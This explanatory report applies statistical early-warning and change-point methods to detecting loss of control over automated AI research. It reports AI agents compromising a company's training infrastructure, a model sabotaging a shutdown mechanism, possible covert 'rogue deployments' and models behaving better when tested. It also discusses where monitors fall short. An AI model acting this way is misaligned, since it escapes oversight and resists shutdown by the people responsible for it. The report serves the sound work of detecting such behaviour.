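# Statistical Early Warning of Loss of Control During Automated AI Research

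## What would be monitored, and what counts as a useful warning

Statistical early warning means watching a stream of measurements for signs that a system is about to go through a regime shift, or has just gone through one. A regime shift is a large and lasting change in how the system behaves. Ecologists have tried this on lakes, and factory engineers have long used a version of it on production lines. The same methods could apply to automated AI research, in which AI systems do part of the work of producing new AI systems. People could lose control of that work, and the hope is that some measurement they already collect would change early enough for them to step in.

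*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems can take over part of any of these steps. A self-improvement cycle is one round in which AI systems help to build, train and test the model that succeeds them. If a system designed and developed its successor entirely by itself, that would be what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls "recursive self-improvement" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

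### How far automation had come by late 2026

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it end to end from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the output.

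OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports a similar situation. The company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. Its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

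How much all this speeds up progress is harder to establish. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

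In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that the loop could keep accelerating without extra people or computing power only if each one-point rise on a standard index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it is increasing. Some outsiders were unimpressed by the June figures. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that more AI-written code shows a helpful technology and no "great leap". This is a fair criticism of counting lines of code, but it applies less to METR's later assessment, which drew on internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews.

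### Growth, misbehaviour and loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer prevent, correct or reverse what an AI system does against their intentions. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way. Loss of control comes in degrees, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts cases by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way). On any of these accounts, loss of control depends on what people can still do about the system, which makes it easy to confuse with two other changes that are much simpler to measure.

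One change that could be monitored is faster growth in capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that, with the break in April 2024. The change was statistically clear, but it was not a loss of control. It coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers built on purpose.

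The other is worsening behaviour. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. People could still stop the agents, but that ability may be less secure than the episode suggests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment conducted with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment found it plausible that agents working inside such companies were both able and motivated to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

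People can also lose the ability to correct a system whose behaviour has not changed. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. The gap widens if agents produce more code than anyone can review, or if researchers lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

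The changes can reinforce one another. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. In that scenario, misbehaviour would rise before control was lost, so detecting the rise would give early warning. If people instead lose control because reviewers stop reviewing, a monitor of misbehaviour could stay flat throughout.

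### What there is to measure

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for AI companies to track, and several would make usable time series. The companies already collect others in their ordinary work. These series differ greatly in how fast their data arrive.

| Series | How often a new value arrives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of misbehaviour in tests | Once per model, or once per training checkpoint if the developer repeats the tests | Models may recognise a test and behave better in it |
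| Share of planted sabotage that oversight catches | Once per exercise | The saboteur acts on instruction, in a sandbox |
| Flags from automated monitors of working agents | Many times a day | The count rises when monitoring expands |
| Human corrections and takeovers | Many times a day | The count falls if people stop checking |
| Time to discover and correct a fault | Once per fault, sometimes long afterwards | Faults nobody has found are missing |
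| Share of research done by AI | Daily from usage logs; once per model or per survey from staff estimates | Doing more work is not the same as escaping control |

A series with one value per model gains only a handful of points a year, too few to estimate a trend in variance with any confidence. Anthropic's chart of how often Claude succeeds in coding sessions, for example, compares six model versions. A log of human corrections can gather thousands of entries between two releases. But the slower series tend to be the ones that measure what people care about, while the faster ones are by-products of daily work, and their meaning changes as the work does.

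The rate of human corrections is the best example of a measure that is hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude fell steadily for a year, even on the most open-ended tasks, and takes this as evidence that the code works. The code probably does work, but the rate would also fall if staff had grown too busy or too trusting to intervene. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest available proxy for human understanding, but point out that it cannot distinguish an engineer who understands the code from one who simply asks again when the output looks wrong. Someone monitoring this rate for loss of control would not know whether to treat a rise or a fall as a warning.

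Measuring the time needed to find a fault has a different flaw. Last month's record contains only the faults found within a month, so recent performance always looks better than it was. Staff surveys are slow and fragile. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a bigger sample.

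Even a perfectly measured shift can have an innocent cause. In August 2026 OpenAI imposed extra security rules on its Astra model. The following week, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads it analysed, and researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models. Any competent detector monitoring that allocation would have raised an alarm about a real change, but one caused by people tightening their control.

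Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures of this kind. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has proposed a value at which any of these figures would trigger a limit on its research.

### Scoring an alarm

Choosing such a value trades one kind of error for another. Suppose a monitor gives each of 100 systems a high, medium or low score, and 10 of those systems will go through a regime shift in the coming year.

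| Score | Systems that later shift | Systems that do not |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 9 |
| Medium | 3 | 27 |
| Low | 1 | 54 |
| Total | 10 | 90 |

If the operators raise an alarm only at a high score, they get 6 hits (alarms on systems that later shift), 4 misses (shifts without an alarm) and 9 false alarms (alarms on systems that do not shift). The hit rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the false alarm rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. If they also raise an alarm at a medium score, the hit rate rises to 90% and the false alarm rate to 40%.

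The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible alarm threshold. In the example, it runs from the origin through (10%, 60%) and (40%, 90%) to (100%, 100%), and the area under it, or AUC, is 0.825. The AUC is the chance that the indicator gives a higher score to a randomly chosen system that will shift than to a randomly chosen one that will not, counting ties as half. Pairing each of the 10 systems that shift with each of the 90 that do not makes 900 pairs. The shifting system scores higher in 648 of them and ties in 189, which gives 742.5 out of 900, or 0.825. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect indicator would give 1.

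An AUC of 0.825 is a poor guide to how likely an alarm is to be right, because AUC doesn't depend on how common shifts are. At the stricter threshold, 6 of the 15 alarms are right. If only 1 system in 100 were going to shift, the same hit and false alarm rates would make about 6% of alarms right, but the AUC would stay the same. Nobody knows how common loss of control would be among AI research programmes. There is also no set of past cases from which to calculate a hit rate, so any AUC for these methods has to come from another kind of system or from a simulation.

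The ROC curve also leaves out lead time, the interval between an alarm and the shift it warns of. A hit is useful only if that interval is longer than people need to respond. OpenAI was still testing its repairs more than two weeks after it shut down its training service in July. An alarm one day before an irreversible change would count as a hit in the table but come too late to help. Frequent checking also produces more false alarms. A monitor that runs every hour, with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, will produce one about every four days.

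### Two questions, and the alternative of expert judgement

The statistical methods try either to warn of a coming change or to detect one that has already happened. The idea behind advance warning came from physics and ecology, where researchers noticed that some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. Detection methods come from factory quality control, where engineers want to know as soon as possible that a machine has slipped out of adjustment. Methods such as CUSUM add up small pieces of evidence and raise an alarm when the total crosses a set level.

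Only the first kind of method is meant to forecast a change, which makes it more attractive when people may be unable to undo that change. The second can still give early warning if it is applied to the right series. For example, it can detect a jump in the rate at which agents evade their monitors only after the jump has happened, but quick detection leaves time to act if people can still switch the agents off.

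Analysts can also put both questions to experts instead of using statistical alarms. In a February 2026 report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly propose borrowing "indications and warning" from intelligence work. American analysts developed the practice during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. An indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it is happening. They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong objective in a new situation) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. One indication they cite is an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

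Warning levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 1, indications appear only in research settings. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators together in one system. Level 4 covers widespread incidents and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have failed and corrections no longer work.

This approach has the advantage of needing no baseline, the long record of normal behaviour on which a statistical alarm depends, so a single well-documented incident can raise the level. But the scale doesn't define "sporadic" or "widespread" numerically, so two analysts could rate the same month differently, and nobody can calculate how often it would give a false alarm. Level 0 is already ruled out, because it requires that no indications exist even in research, and the report documents many. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues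 decline to say which level applies today. They also concede that the warning may come too late, because by Level 4 the systems in question may already be in wide use and may act too fast for people to contain them.

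## Why recovery slows before some transitions and not others

Statistics can forecast a regime shift only if something measurable weakens before the shift. In the theory of critical slowing down, this is the pull that returns a system to its steady state, the value where it settles when undisturbed. Physicists first noticed the effect in magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. Wissel later applied the idea to simple models of changing systems, according to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026). An influential 2009 review in Nature by Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that signs of the same effect might appear before sudden shifts in lakes, climates and financial markets.

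A bifurcation is the point at which a slow change in conditions alters the number or stability of a system's steady states. A regime shift caused by a bifurcation is called a critical transition. Researchers treat a rise in certain statistics, called early warning signals, as a sign that a critical transition is approaching.

### How a weaker pull changes the data

Suppose a measurement fluctuates around its steady state, and let x be its distance from that state. A restoring pull shrinks the distance at rate k, while random shocks of strength s keep disturbing it:

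dx = −kx dt + s dW

Here dt is a short time interval and dW is a random shock that averages zero and does not depend on earlier shocks. Without the shocks, a deviation of size x₀ would shrink to x₀e^(−kt) after time t. About 63% of it would be gone after time 1/k, so 1/k is a natural measure of recovery time.

Over a short interval dt, the pull shrinks every deviation by a fraction k dt. Variance depends on squared deviations, so the pull shrinks the variance V by a fraction 2k dt, while the shocks add s² dt. V stops changing when the two effects balance, at 2kV = s², which gives V = s²/(2k).

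Over an interval d, the pull shrinks a deviation to e^(−kd) of its original size, and the shocks that arrive in the meantime are independent of the starting value. The correlation between the values at the start and end of the interval is therefore e^(−kd). If measurements are d apart, this is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it.

Both statistics rise as k falls. The simplest model of why k would fall before a transition is the fold bifurcation:

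dx/dt = m − x²

Now x is the state itself, and m describes how favourable outside conditions are. When m is positive, the system has steady states at √m and −√m. Near the upper one, a small deviation shrinks at rate k = 2√m. Near the lower one, deviations grow at the same rate, so if a shock pushes x below it, x keeps falling. As conditions worsen, the two states move towards each other, and at m = 0 they merge and k reaches zero. When m is negative, the model has no steady state, but a real system would usually fall until it reached a quite different one.

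The table gives the results for s = 0.1 and d = 1.

| m | k | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Standard deviations to the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 14 |
| 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 5 |
| 0.0156 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 1.8 |

When k falls from 1 to 0.25, the variance quadruples and the autocorrelation roughly doubles. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) explain this in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* by comparing the system to a ball in a valley. As the system nears the fold, the valley flattens, so the ball rolls back more slowly and wanders further. They use a model of grazed land in which vegetation collapses at one grazing rate and recovers only if grazing drops below a second, lower rate. This gap, called hysteresis, is the main reason people want a warning of fold transitions in particular.

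### The usual procedure, and the analyst's choices

Nobody can observe k or m directly, so analysts estimate the symptoms from data. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, demonstrated the standard procedure on a simulated pasture, where they knew the right answer. Grazing increased steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the vegetation collapsed at about step 970. They then did the following:

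1. They cut the series just before the collapse and checked that the points were evenly spaced.
2. They subtracted a smoothed version of the series, so that slow drift in the average would not count as fluctuation. The smoothing bandwidth was 10% of the series length.
3. They calculated the standard deviation and lag-1 autocorrelation in a window of 485 points, half the series, then moved the window along and repeated the calculation up to the end.
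4. They measured the trend in each statistic with Kendall's tau. This compares every pair of windows and subtracts the share in which the later value is lower from the share in which it is higher. A perfectly steady rise gives 1 and a perfectly steady fall gives −1. Autocorrelation scored 0.944.
5. They compared the result with a null model, a stand-in for a system where nothing is happening. They simulated 1,000 series with the same short-term correlations as the detrended data but no approaching transition, and counted how often chance produced an equally strong trend.

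The p-value was 0.001 or less for autocorrelation but 0.073 for standard deviation. The latter is above the usual 5% threshold, even though the fold was real and the series had nearly a thousand points.

The null model is essential because neighbouring windows share almost all their data. If a 485-point window moves by one step, 484 of its points stay the same. The indicator therefore drifts smoothly up or down for long stretches, and a large tau can appear in a system that isn't changing. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn that ordinary significance tests, which assume independent points, can badly overstate the evidence here.

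The analyst's choices of smoothing bandwidth, window length and method for filling gaps can change the result. If the smoothed trend follows the data too closely, subtracting it removes the fluctuations that should grow before a transition. Dakos and colleagues found that the standard deviation could even trend downwards with a small bandwidth. A longer window gives more precise estimates but mixes recent changes with older ones. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 observations per window. Filling gaps by interpolation can create spurious correlations. Analysts usually check their results by repeating the analysis over a wide range of windows and bandwidths, and Dakos and colleagues found that the autocorrelation trend held for every combination they tried.

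The first step is harder to fix because the researchers knew when the collapse had happened and cut the series there, while someone monitoring a live system has no known collapse date to use. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) note in *Early warning signals* that researchers studying ancient climates could tune their choices on several past transitions. AI research does not have several past transitions to use in this way.

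### Shifts that arrive without slowing

The procedure can work only if the steady state weakens before the shift. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes distinguish transitions caused by a bifurcation from those caused by noise, the speed of change, or sudden shocks.

Noise can carry a system past the point of no return while k stays constant. The average wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier between the two states, divided by s². In the fold example, the standard formula for escape times gives a mean wait of roughly 800 time units at k = 0.5 but only about 40 at k = 0.25, where the barrier is so low that the formula is rough. A system that stayed in the conditions in the table's bottom row would soon cross the barrier by chance, without reaching the fold.

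Growing noise can raise the variance even when recovery doesn't slow. If s doubles and k stays at 1, the variance rises from 0.005 to 0.02, as it did when recovery slowed. The autocorrelation stays at 0.37, though, so looking at both statistics helps tell the two causes apart. It helps less if the shocks become more persistent, because then autocorrelation rises too.

Simulations in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a 2016 study of financial crashes, showed no consistent warning when strong but constant noise caused the shift. In 2012, the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings had shown that selecting historical records because they end in a sudden shift can produce an apparent warning, even when every shift happened purely by chance. John Drake, another ecologist, replied in 2013 that forecasters might be able to exploit this pattern.

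Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, tested the idea on a system with only one stable state, so it had no other state to shift to. From 20,000 simulated series, they kept those in which x by chance reached −4, about 3.6 standard deviations from the steady state. Kendall's tau also tended to be positive in these series.

This happens because large excursions are rare but fast. The wait for one of size L grows as exp(L²/s²), but the excursion's duration grows only as log(L/s). During the excursion, x moves in the same direction step after step, which raises both variance and autocorrelation. Such series do look unusual, as Drake said, but the pattern comes from an excursion already under way, so it leaves little time to respond and is not evidence that a second state exists. The selection problem would also affect tests of these methods on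 AI incidents chosen because they ended badly.

Conditions can also change too fast for a system to keep up. Suppose that both steady states in the fold model slide upwards at speed v while m stays constant. If x is measured relative to the moving states, the equation becomes dx/dt = (m − v) − x². If v is greater than m, the system falls behind, the point of no return catches up with it from below, and it collapses. With m = 0.25, any speed above 0.25 causes collapse, although k would still be 1 if conditions were held fixed at any moment.

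If the speed increases gradually in this example, recovery slows before the shift. Fluctuations around the lagging state die away at rate 2√(m − v), which falls to zero as v approaches m. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that no slowing precedes this kind of shift, which holds if the speed jumps suddenly but is too strong as a general claim.

A sudden shock is the simplest way for a transition to happen without recovery slowing first. A single heatwave can bleach a coral reef, or a huge fire can destroy a forest, without any earlier weakening. But shocks and slow deterioration can combine. Boettiger and colleagues cite the suggestion that climate change had already put ecosystems under near-critical stress when the Chicxulub meteor struck. If so, slowing recovery might have revealed that the ecosystems were vulnerable, but it would not have predicted the meteor.

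They also describe shifts that fit none of these categories neatly. In a model of a three-species food chain, the populations fluctuate chaotically but persist until a small increase in environmental variability wipes out the top predator. The variance doesn't change as that point approaches. In models of vegetation across a landscape, a local collapse can spread and convert the whole area, even though each location on its own is still far from its fold.

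### Harmless changes that also slow down

Slow recovery can cause a false alarm even when chance plays no part, because it reflects high sensitivity to outside conditions, and a system can become very sensitive without being about to collapse. In the fold model, the steady state is √m, so a small lasting change in m moves it by 1/k times that change, where k = 2√m is the recovery rate.

Kéfi and colleagues showed this by altering their grazing model. When the land could support up to 10 units of vegetation, increasing grazing led to a sudden collapse. When it could support only 2 units, the vegetation declined smoothly and reversibly. Variance and autocorrelation still rose, but less steeply. They also examined two other common bifurcations, the transcritical and the Hopf.

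| Type of change | What happens | Recovery rate | Clue in the measured values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | Sudden jump to a distant state | Falls to zero | Little visible warning in the average |
| Transcritical | Smooth decline to zero | Falls to zero | The measured quantity approaches zero |
| Hopf | A steady level turns into repeating cycles | Falls to zero | Fading oscillations after disturbances |
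| Smooth response | Gradual, reversible change | Falls, then recovers, without reaching zero | A steady trend with no jump |

Rising variance and autocorrelation do not distinguish between these transitions. Even a fold is not necessarily harmful, since the same mathematics describes a degraded pasture suddenly recovering. If the theory applied to automated research, slowing could precede a smooth and well-supervised handover of work to AI systems as easily as a loss of control. The indicators also do not measure how far away the change is. Kéfi and colleagues consider them relative measures, meaningful only against a baseline.

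### When variance falls instead

The opposite error is more dangerous, because a system can appear to grow more stable as it approaches collapse. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes a valley that becomes narrower but not deeper. Its sides get steeper, so the ball returns to the bottom faster, and variance and autocorrelation both fall. The ball still escapes sooner, because the edge is closer.

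Narrowing the valley by some factor provably has the same effect on escape as speeding up time by the square of that factor. If the width halves, k quadruples and escapes happen four times as fast. A system that started with k = 0.25 would move to k = 1, the reverse of the worked example, so variance would drop from 0.02 to 0.005 and autocorrelation from 0.78 to 0.37.

Titus and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simulated population that loses territory to a competitor. The species has an Allee effect, so it dies out if its numbers fall below a threshold. As the territory shrank, the usual population size and the threshold moved closer together. Average variance and autocorrelation among the surviving populations fell by more than half, and all 5,000 simulated populations died out within 871 time units.

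When variance falls because the valley is becoming deeper as well as narrower, the system may be safer. When the valley flattens and narrows at the same time, the two effects can cancel out and leave no trend. Variance and autocorrelation can also move in opposite directions. Boettiger and colleagues describe a chaotic model of a hunted population in which variance falls before extinction while autocorrelation rises.

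Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes therefore recommend either using a model of the particular system to work out the expected direction or testing for trends in both directions. A two-way test requires a stronger trend to keep the same false alarm rate. Its results are also harder to act on, because someone who sees the fluctuations shrink can no longer tell whether that is a good sign.

### Flickering between states

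When shocks are large, a system may switch to its alternative state and back several times before it shifts permanently. *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition* (2012), a study of a lake, distinguishes this flickering, a response to relatively large impacts, from critical slowing down, which is slow recovery from small ones.

In *Flickering as an early warning signal*, Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013) tracked standard deviation and autocorrelation in a model of a lake that turns from clear to murky as phosphorus builds up. They gradually raised the phosphorus input over 2,000 time steps and repeated the simulation 200 times. With weak noise, both measures rose before the shift, as expected. With noise five times as strong, the lake began to flicker between clear and murky at about step 800. Standard deviation was already rising by then, but autocorrelation showed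 no apparent change until the flickering started, when it rose sharply.

Flickering is evidence that a second state exists, but it can happen without conditions getting worse. In another set of simulations, the phosphorus input stayed constant and only the noise increased, and the lake still flickered. Analysts can plot how often the system takes each value, look for two clusters, and estimate where the alternative state lies. In the lake model, this method worked only when the system was well inside the range of conditions that allow both states, and it also produced many states that weren't real.

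Near the end of a series, someone watching only the standard deviation could wrongly conclude that the danger is passing. Dakos and colleagues found that in a 10,000-step flickering series, the standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then declined, because by then the pasture was spending most of its time in the collapsed state.

Flickering also depends on whether the system can return to its earlier state. Loss of control could therefore give this warning only if earlier lapses were milder or shorter than the final one.

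### The conditions the theory requires

Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, places these shifts within the theory of fast-slow systems, in which a fast-moving state responds to slowly drifting conditions. The formulas for variance and autocorrelation are reliable only if the drift is slow enough for k to stay nearly constant during one recovery time. In the fold model, this requires 2|dm/dt| to be much smaller than k³. If m changes at a constant rate, this inequality fails before k reaches zero, so the formulas become unreliable just before the transition.

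If m falls by 0.001 per time unit, k takes about 234 time units to fall from 1 to 0.25, which gives about 234 measurements at one per unit. A developer that recorded one value per model and released four models a year would need about 58 years to collect that many. Conditions in AI research are unlikely to drift that slowly.

Measurements must be closer together than the recovery time, so taking the same readings less often would not solve the problem. In the worked example, with readings 10 units apart, the autocorrelation would rise only from almost zero to 0.08.

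The noise must be small compared with the distance to the point of no return, or chance will cause the shift first. But it must also be large enough to stand out from measurement error. Suppose that at k = 1 the error has the same variance as the real fluctuations. The observed autocorrelation would then be about 0.18 instead of 0.37. If the operators then installed a perfect instrument, the observed autocorrelation would double even though recovery had not changed. An AI developer could create a false warning this way by replacing its misbehaviour monitor with a more accurate one.

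Finally, the measured variable has to reflect the slowest part of the recovery. A system with many parts recovers at different speeds in different directions, and only the slowest of these speeds approaches zero at a fold. Boettiger and colleagues describe work by Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos on a model with juvenile animals, adults and predators. When random shocks affected only the juveniles, variance and autocorrelation rose only in the juvenile numbers before the collapse. When identical shocks hit all three groups, the warning disappeared. For a similar reason, a loss of understanding might not show up in a log of human corrections to AI work.

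## How sequential change-point tests work

The methods in the previous section look for a weakening that comes before a regime shift. A sequential change-point test checks data as they arrive and raises an alarm when their distribution seems to have changed. It doesn't require a theory of why the change happens, and the system doesn't have to approach a bifurcation slowly. But the test has to keep false alarms rare no matter how often someone checks the data.

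### Why repeating an ordinary test goes wrong

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time if the analyst runs it once. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) works out what happens if doctors keep testing the accumulating results of a trial in which both treatments are equally good.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
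|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

With repeated testing, the chance of at least one false alarm grows slowly because neighbouring tests share most of their data. For ten tests on separate data, each at the 5% level, it would be 40%. But the chance keeps growing for as long as testing continues. Once the record is a hundred times as long, the original data make up only 1% of it, so the latest test is nearly independent of the first and can raise a new false alarm.

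Pocock's remedy was a stricter p-value limit for each test. With ten planned tests, a limit of about 1% keeps the overall error rate near 5%. In one lymphoma trial, the last of five analyses gave a p-value below 0.05 but above the corrected limit of 0.0158, so Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

This works for a trial with a planned end, but a monitor of AI research would have no last test. Old data would also dilute new data. Suppose agents misbehave in 1% of the first 100,000 sessions and 2% of the next 5,000. The rate over the whole record would then be only 1.05%.

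### CUSUM

Factories had used control charts since the 1920s and 1930s, but the early ones judged each measurement on its own and so missed small, lasting changes. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the evidence up. The resulting test, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), compares two descriptions of the data: f₀, their normal distribution, and f₁, the distribution expected after a change. For each observation x, it uses the log-likelihood ratio (all logarithms here are natural):

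ℓ = log(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

This is positive if x is more probable under f₁ and negative if it is more probable under f₀. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, ℓ averages less than zero before the change and more than zero after it. A running total of ℓ therefore drifts downwards and then turns up. CUSUM measures how far the total has climbed from its lowest point:

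W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t), starting from W_0 = 0

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold h. Resetting at zero prevents the dilution, because evidence against a change can't build up during a long quiet period and cancel out new evidence for one. W also equals the total evidence for a change at the best-fitting start date, so nobody has to guess when the change began.

Suppose a developer scores batches of agents' work for misbehaviour, and the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the agents behave normally. The developer wants to detect a rise of one standard deviation in the mean score. The log-likelihood ratio for a batch with score x is then x − 0.5. In this invented example, the rise happens after batch 5 and the alarm threshold h is 3.

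| Batch | Score x | ℓ = x − 0.5 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.9 (alarm) |

The alarm comes five batches after the change. No single score reached 2, so a chart that compared each score separately with a limit of two standard deviations would not have raised an alarm. W was last at zero in batch 4, so the estimated start of the change is batch 5, which is one batch too early. With this threshold, false alarms would occur about once every 120 batches.

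### The Shiryaev–Roberts rule

CUSUM keeps only the evidence for the best-fitting starting date. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting date:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × exp(ℓ_t), starting from R_0 = 0

In the example, R stays below 3 through batch 5, then is 11, 11, 33, 46 and 189 in batches 6 to 10. With an alarm level of 100, the alarm would also have sounded at batch 10.

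While nothing has changed, R takes an average of at least 100 observations to reach the alarm level of 100. This is because the likelihood ratio for each starting date averages exactly 1, so R grows by an average of 1 per observation. CUSUM has a similar guarantee if h is the logarithm of 100, or 4.6, but with that threshold it would not have raised an alarm at batch 10.

The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts matters less than the choice of what to monitor. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reports that CUSUM tends to be faster when the change comes early and Shiryaev–Roberts when it comes late. CUSUM also provably minimises the worst-case average delay.

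### How long detection takes

The average run length, A, is the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Raising the threshold increases both. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved how good the bargain can be. To first order, the average delay in the worst case is at least

log A / I

where I is the average of ℓ after the change. Statisticians call I the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how much information each observation carries about the change. Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves this bound as A becomes very large. The reasoning is roughly that the sum needs to reach log A to keep false alarms that rare, and after the change it climbs by I per observation.

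Making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay, because the delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of A. Going from one false alarm per thousand observations to one per million only doubles the delay. Small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. For normally distributed data, a shift of δ standard deviations in the mean gives I = δ²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the delay.

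For a misbehaviour rate that rises from 1% to 2%,

I = 0.02 × log(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × log(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

The natural logarithm of 1,000,000 is 13.8, and 13.8 divided by 0.0039 is about 3,500. The table shows the same calculation for a rarer kind of misbehaviour and for a series with one value per self-improvement cycle.

| Change to detect | Average run length | I | First-order delay | Finer estimate |
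|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate rises from 1% to 2% | 1,000,000 sessions | 0.0039 | 3,500 sessions | 1,800 |
| Rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 1,000,000 sessions | 0.00039 | 36,000 sessions | 12,000 |
| Score shifts by one standard deviation | 100 cycles | 0.5 | 9 cycles | 6 |

At these values of A, the first-order approximations are too high for a well-tuned CUSUM. A standard refinement gives an average run length of (e^h − h − 1)/I₀ and a delay of (h − 1 + e^−h)/I. Here I₀ is the running total's average fall per observation before the change, and h includes the small amount by which W typically overshoots its threshold. Solving the first formula for h and substituting it into the second gives the last column.

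The first-order figures are still useful because they approximate the delay of a CUSUM with the simple, safe threshold h = log A. In the first row, that threshold would produce only one false alarm in hundreds of millions of sessions. This extra margin is valuable when the baseline is uncertain.

An organisation that logged 10,000 agent sessions a day would collect 3,500 in under nine hours and 36,000 in less than four days. Detecting a doubling in the rate of the rarer misbehaviour takes ten times as many sessions but about the same number of incidents, roughly 70 by the first-order figures. Many incidents would therefore have to happen before a monitor could detect such a change, even if the behaviour were very rare and very serious.

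The sparse case is much worse. At four models a year, six cycles take a year and a half, and nine take more than two years. If AI shortened the cycle, the alarm would come sooner, but developers would still have built six to nine more generations of models by then.

A test with an average run length of 100 cycles can still raise a false alarm much earlier. Xie and colleagues note that the wait for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of one in the first ten cycles is nearly 10%.

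### Testing by betting

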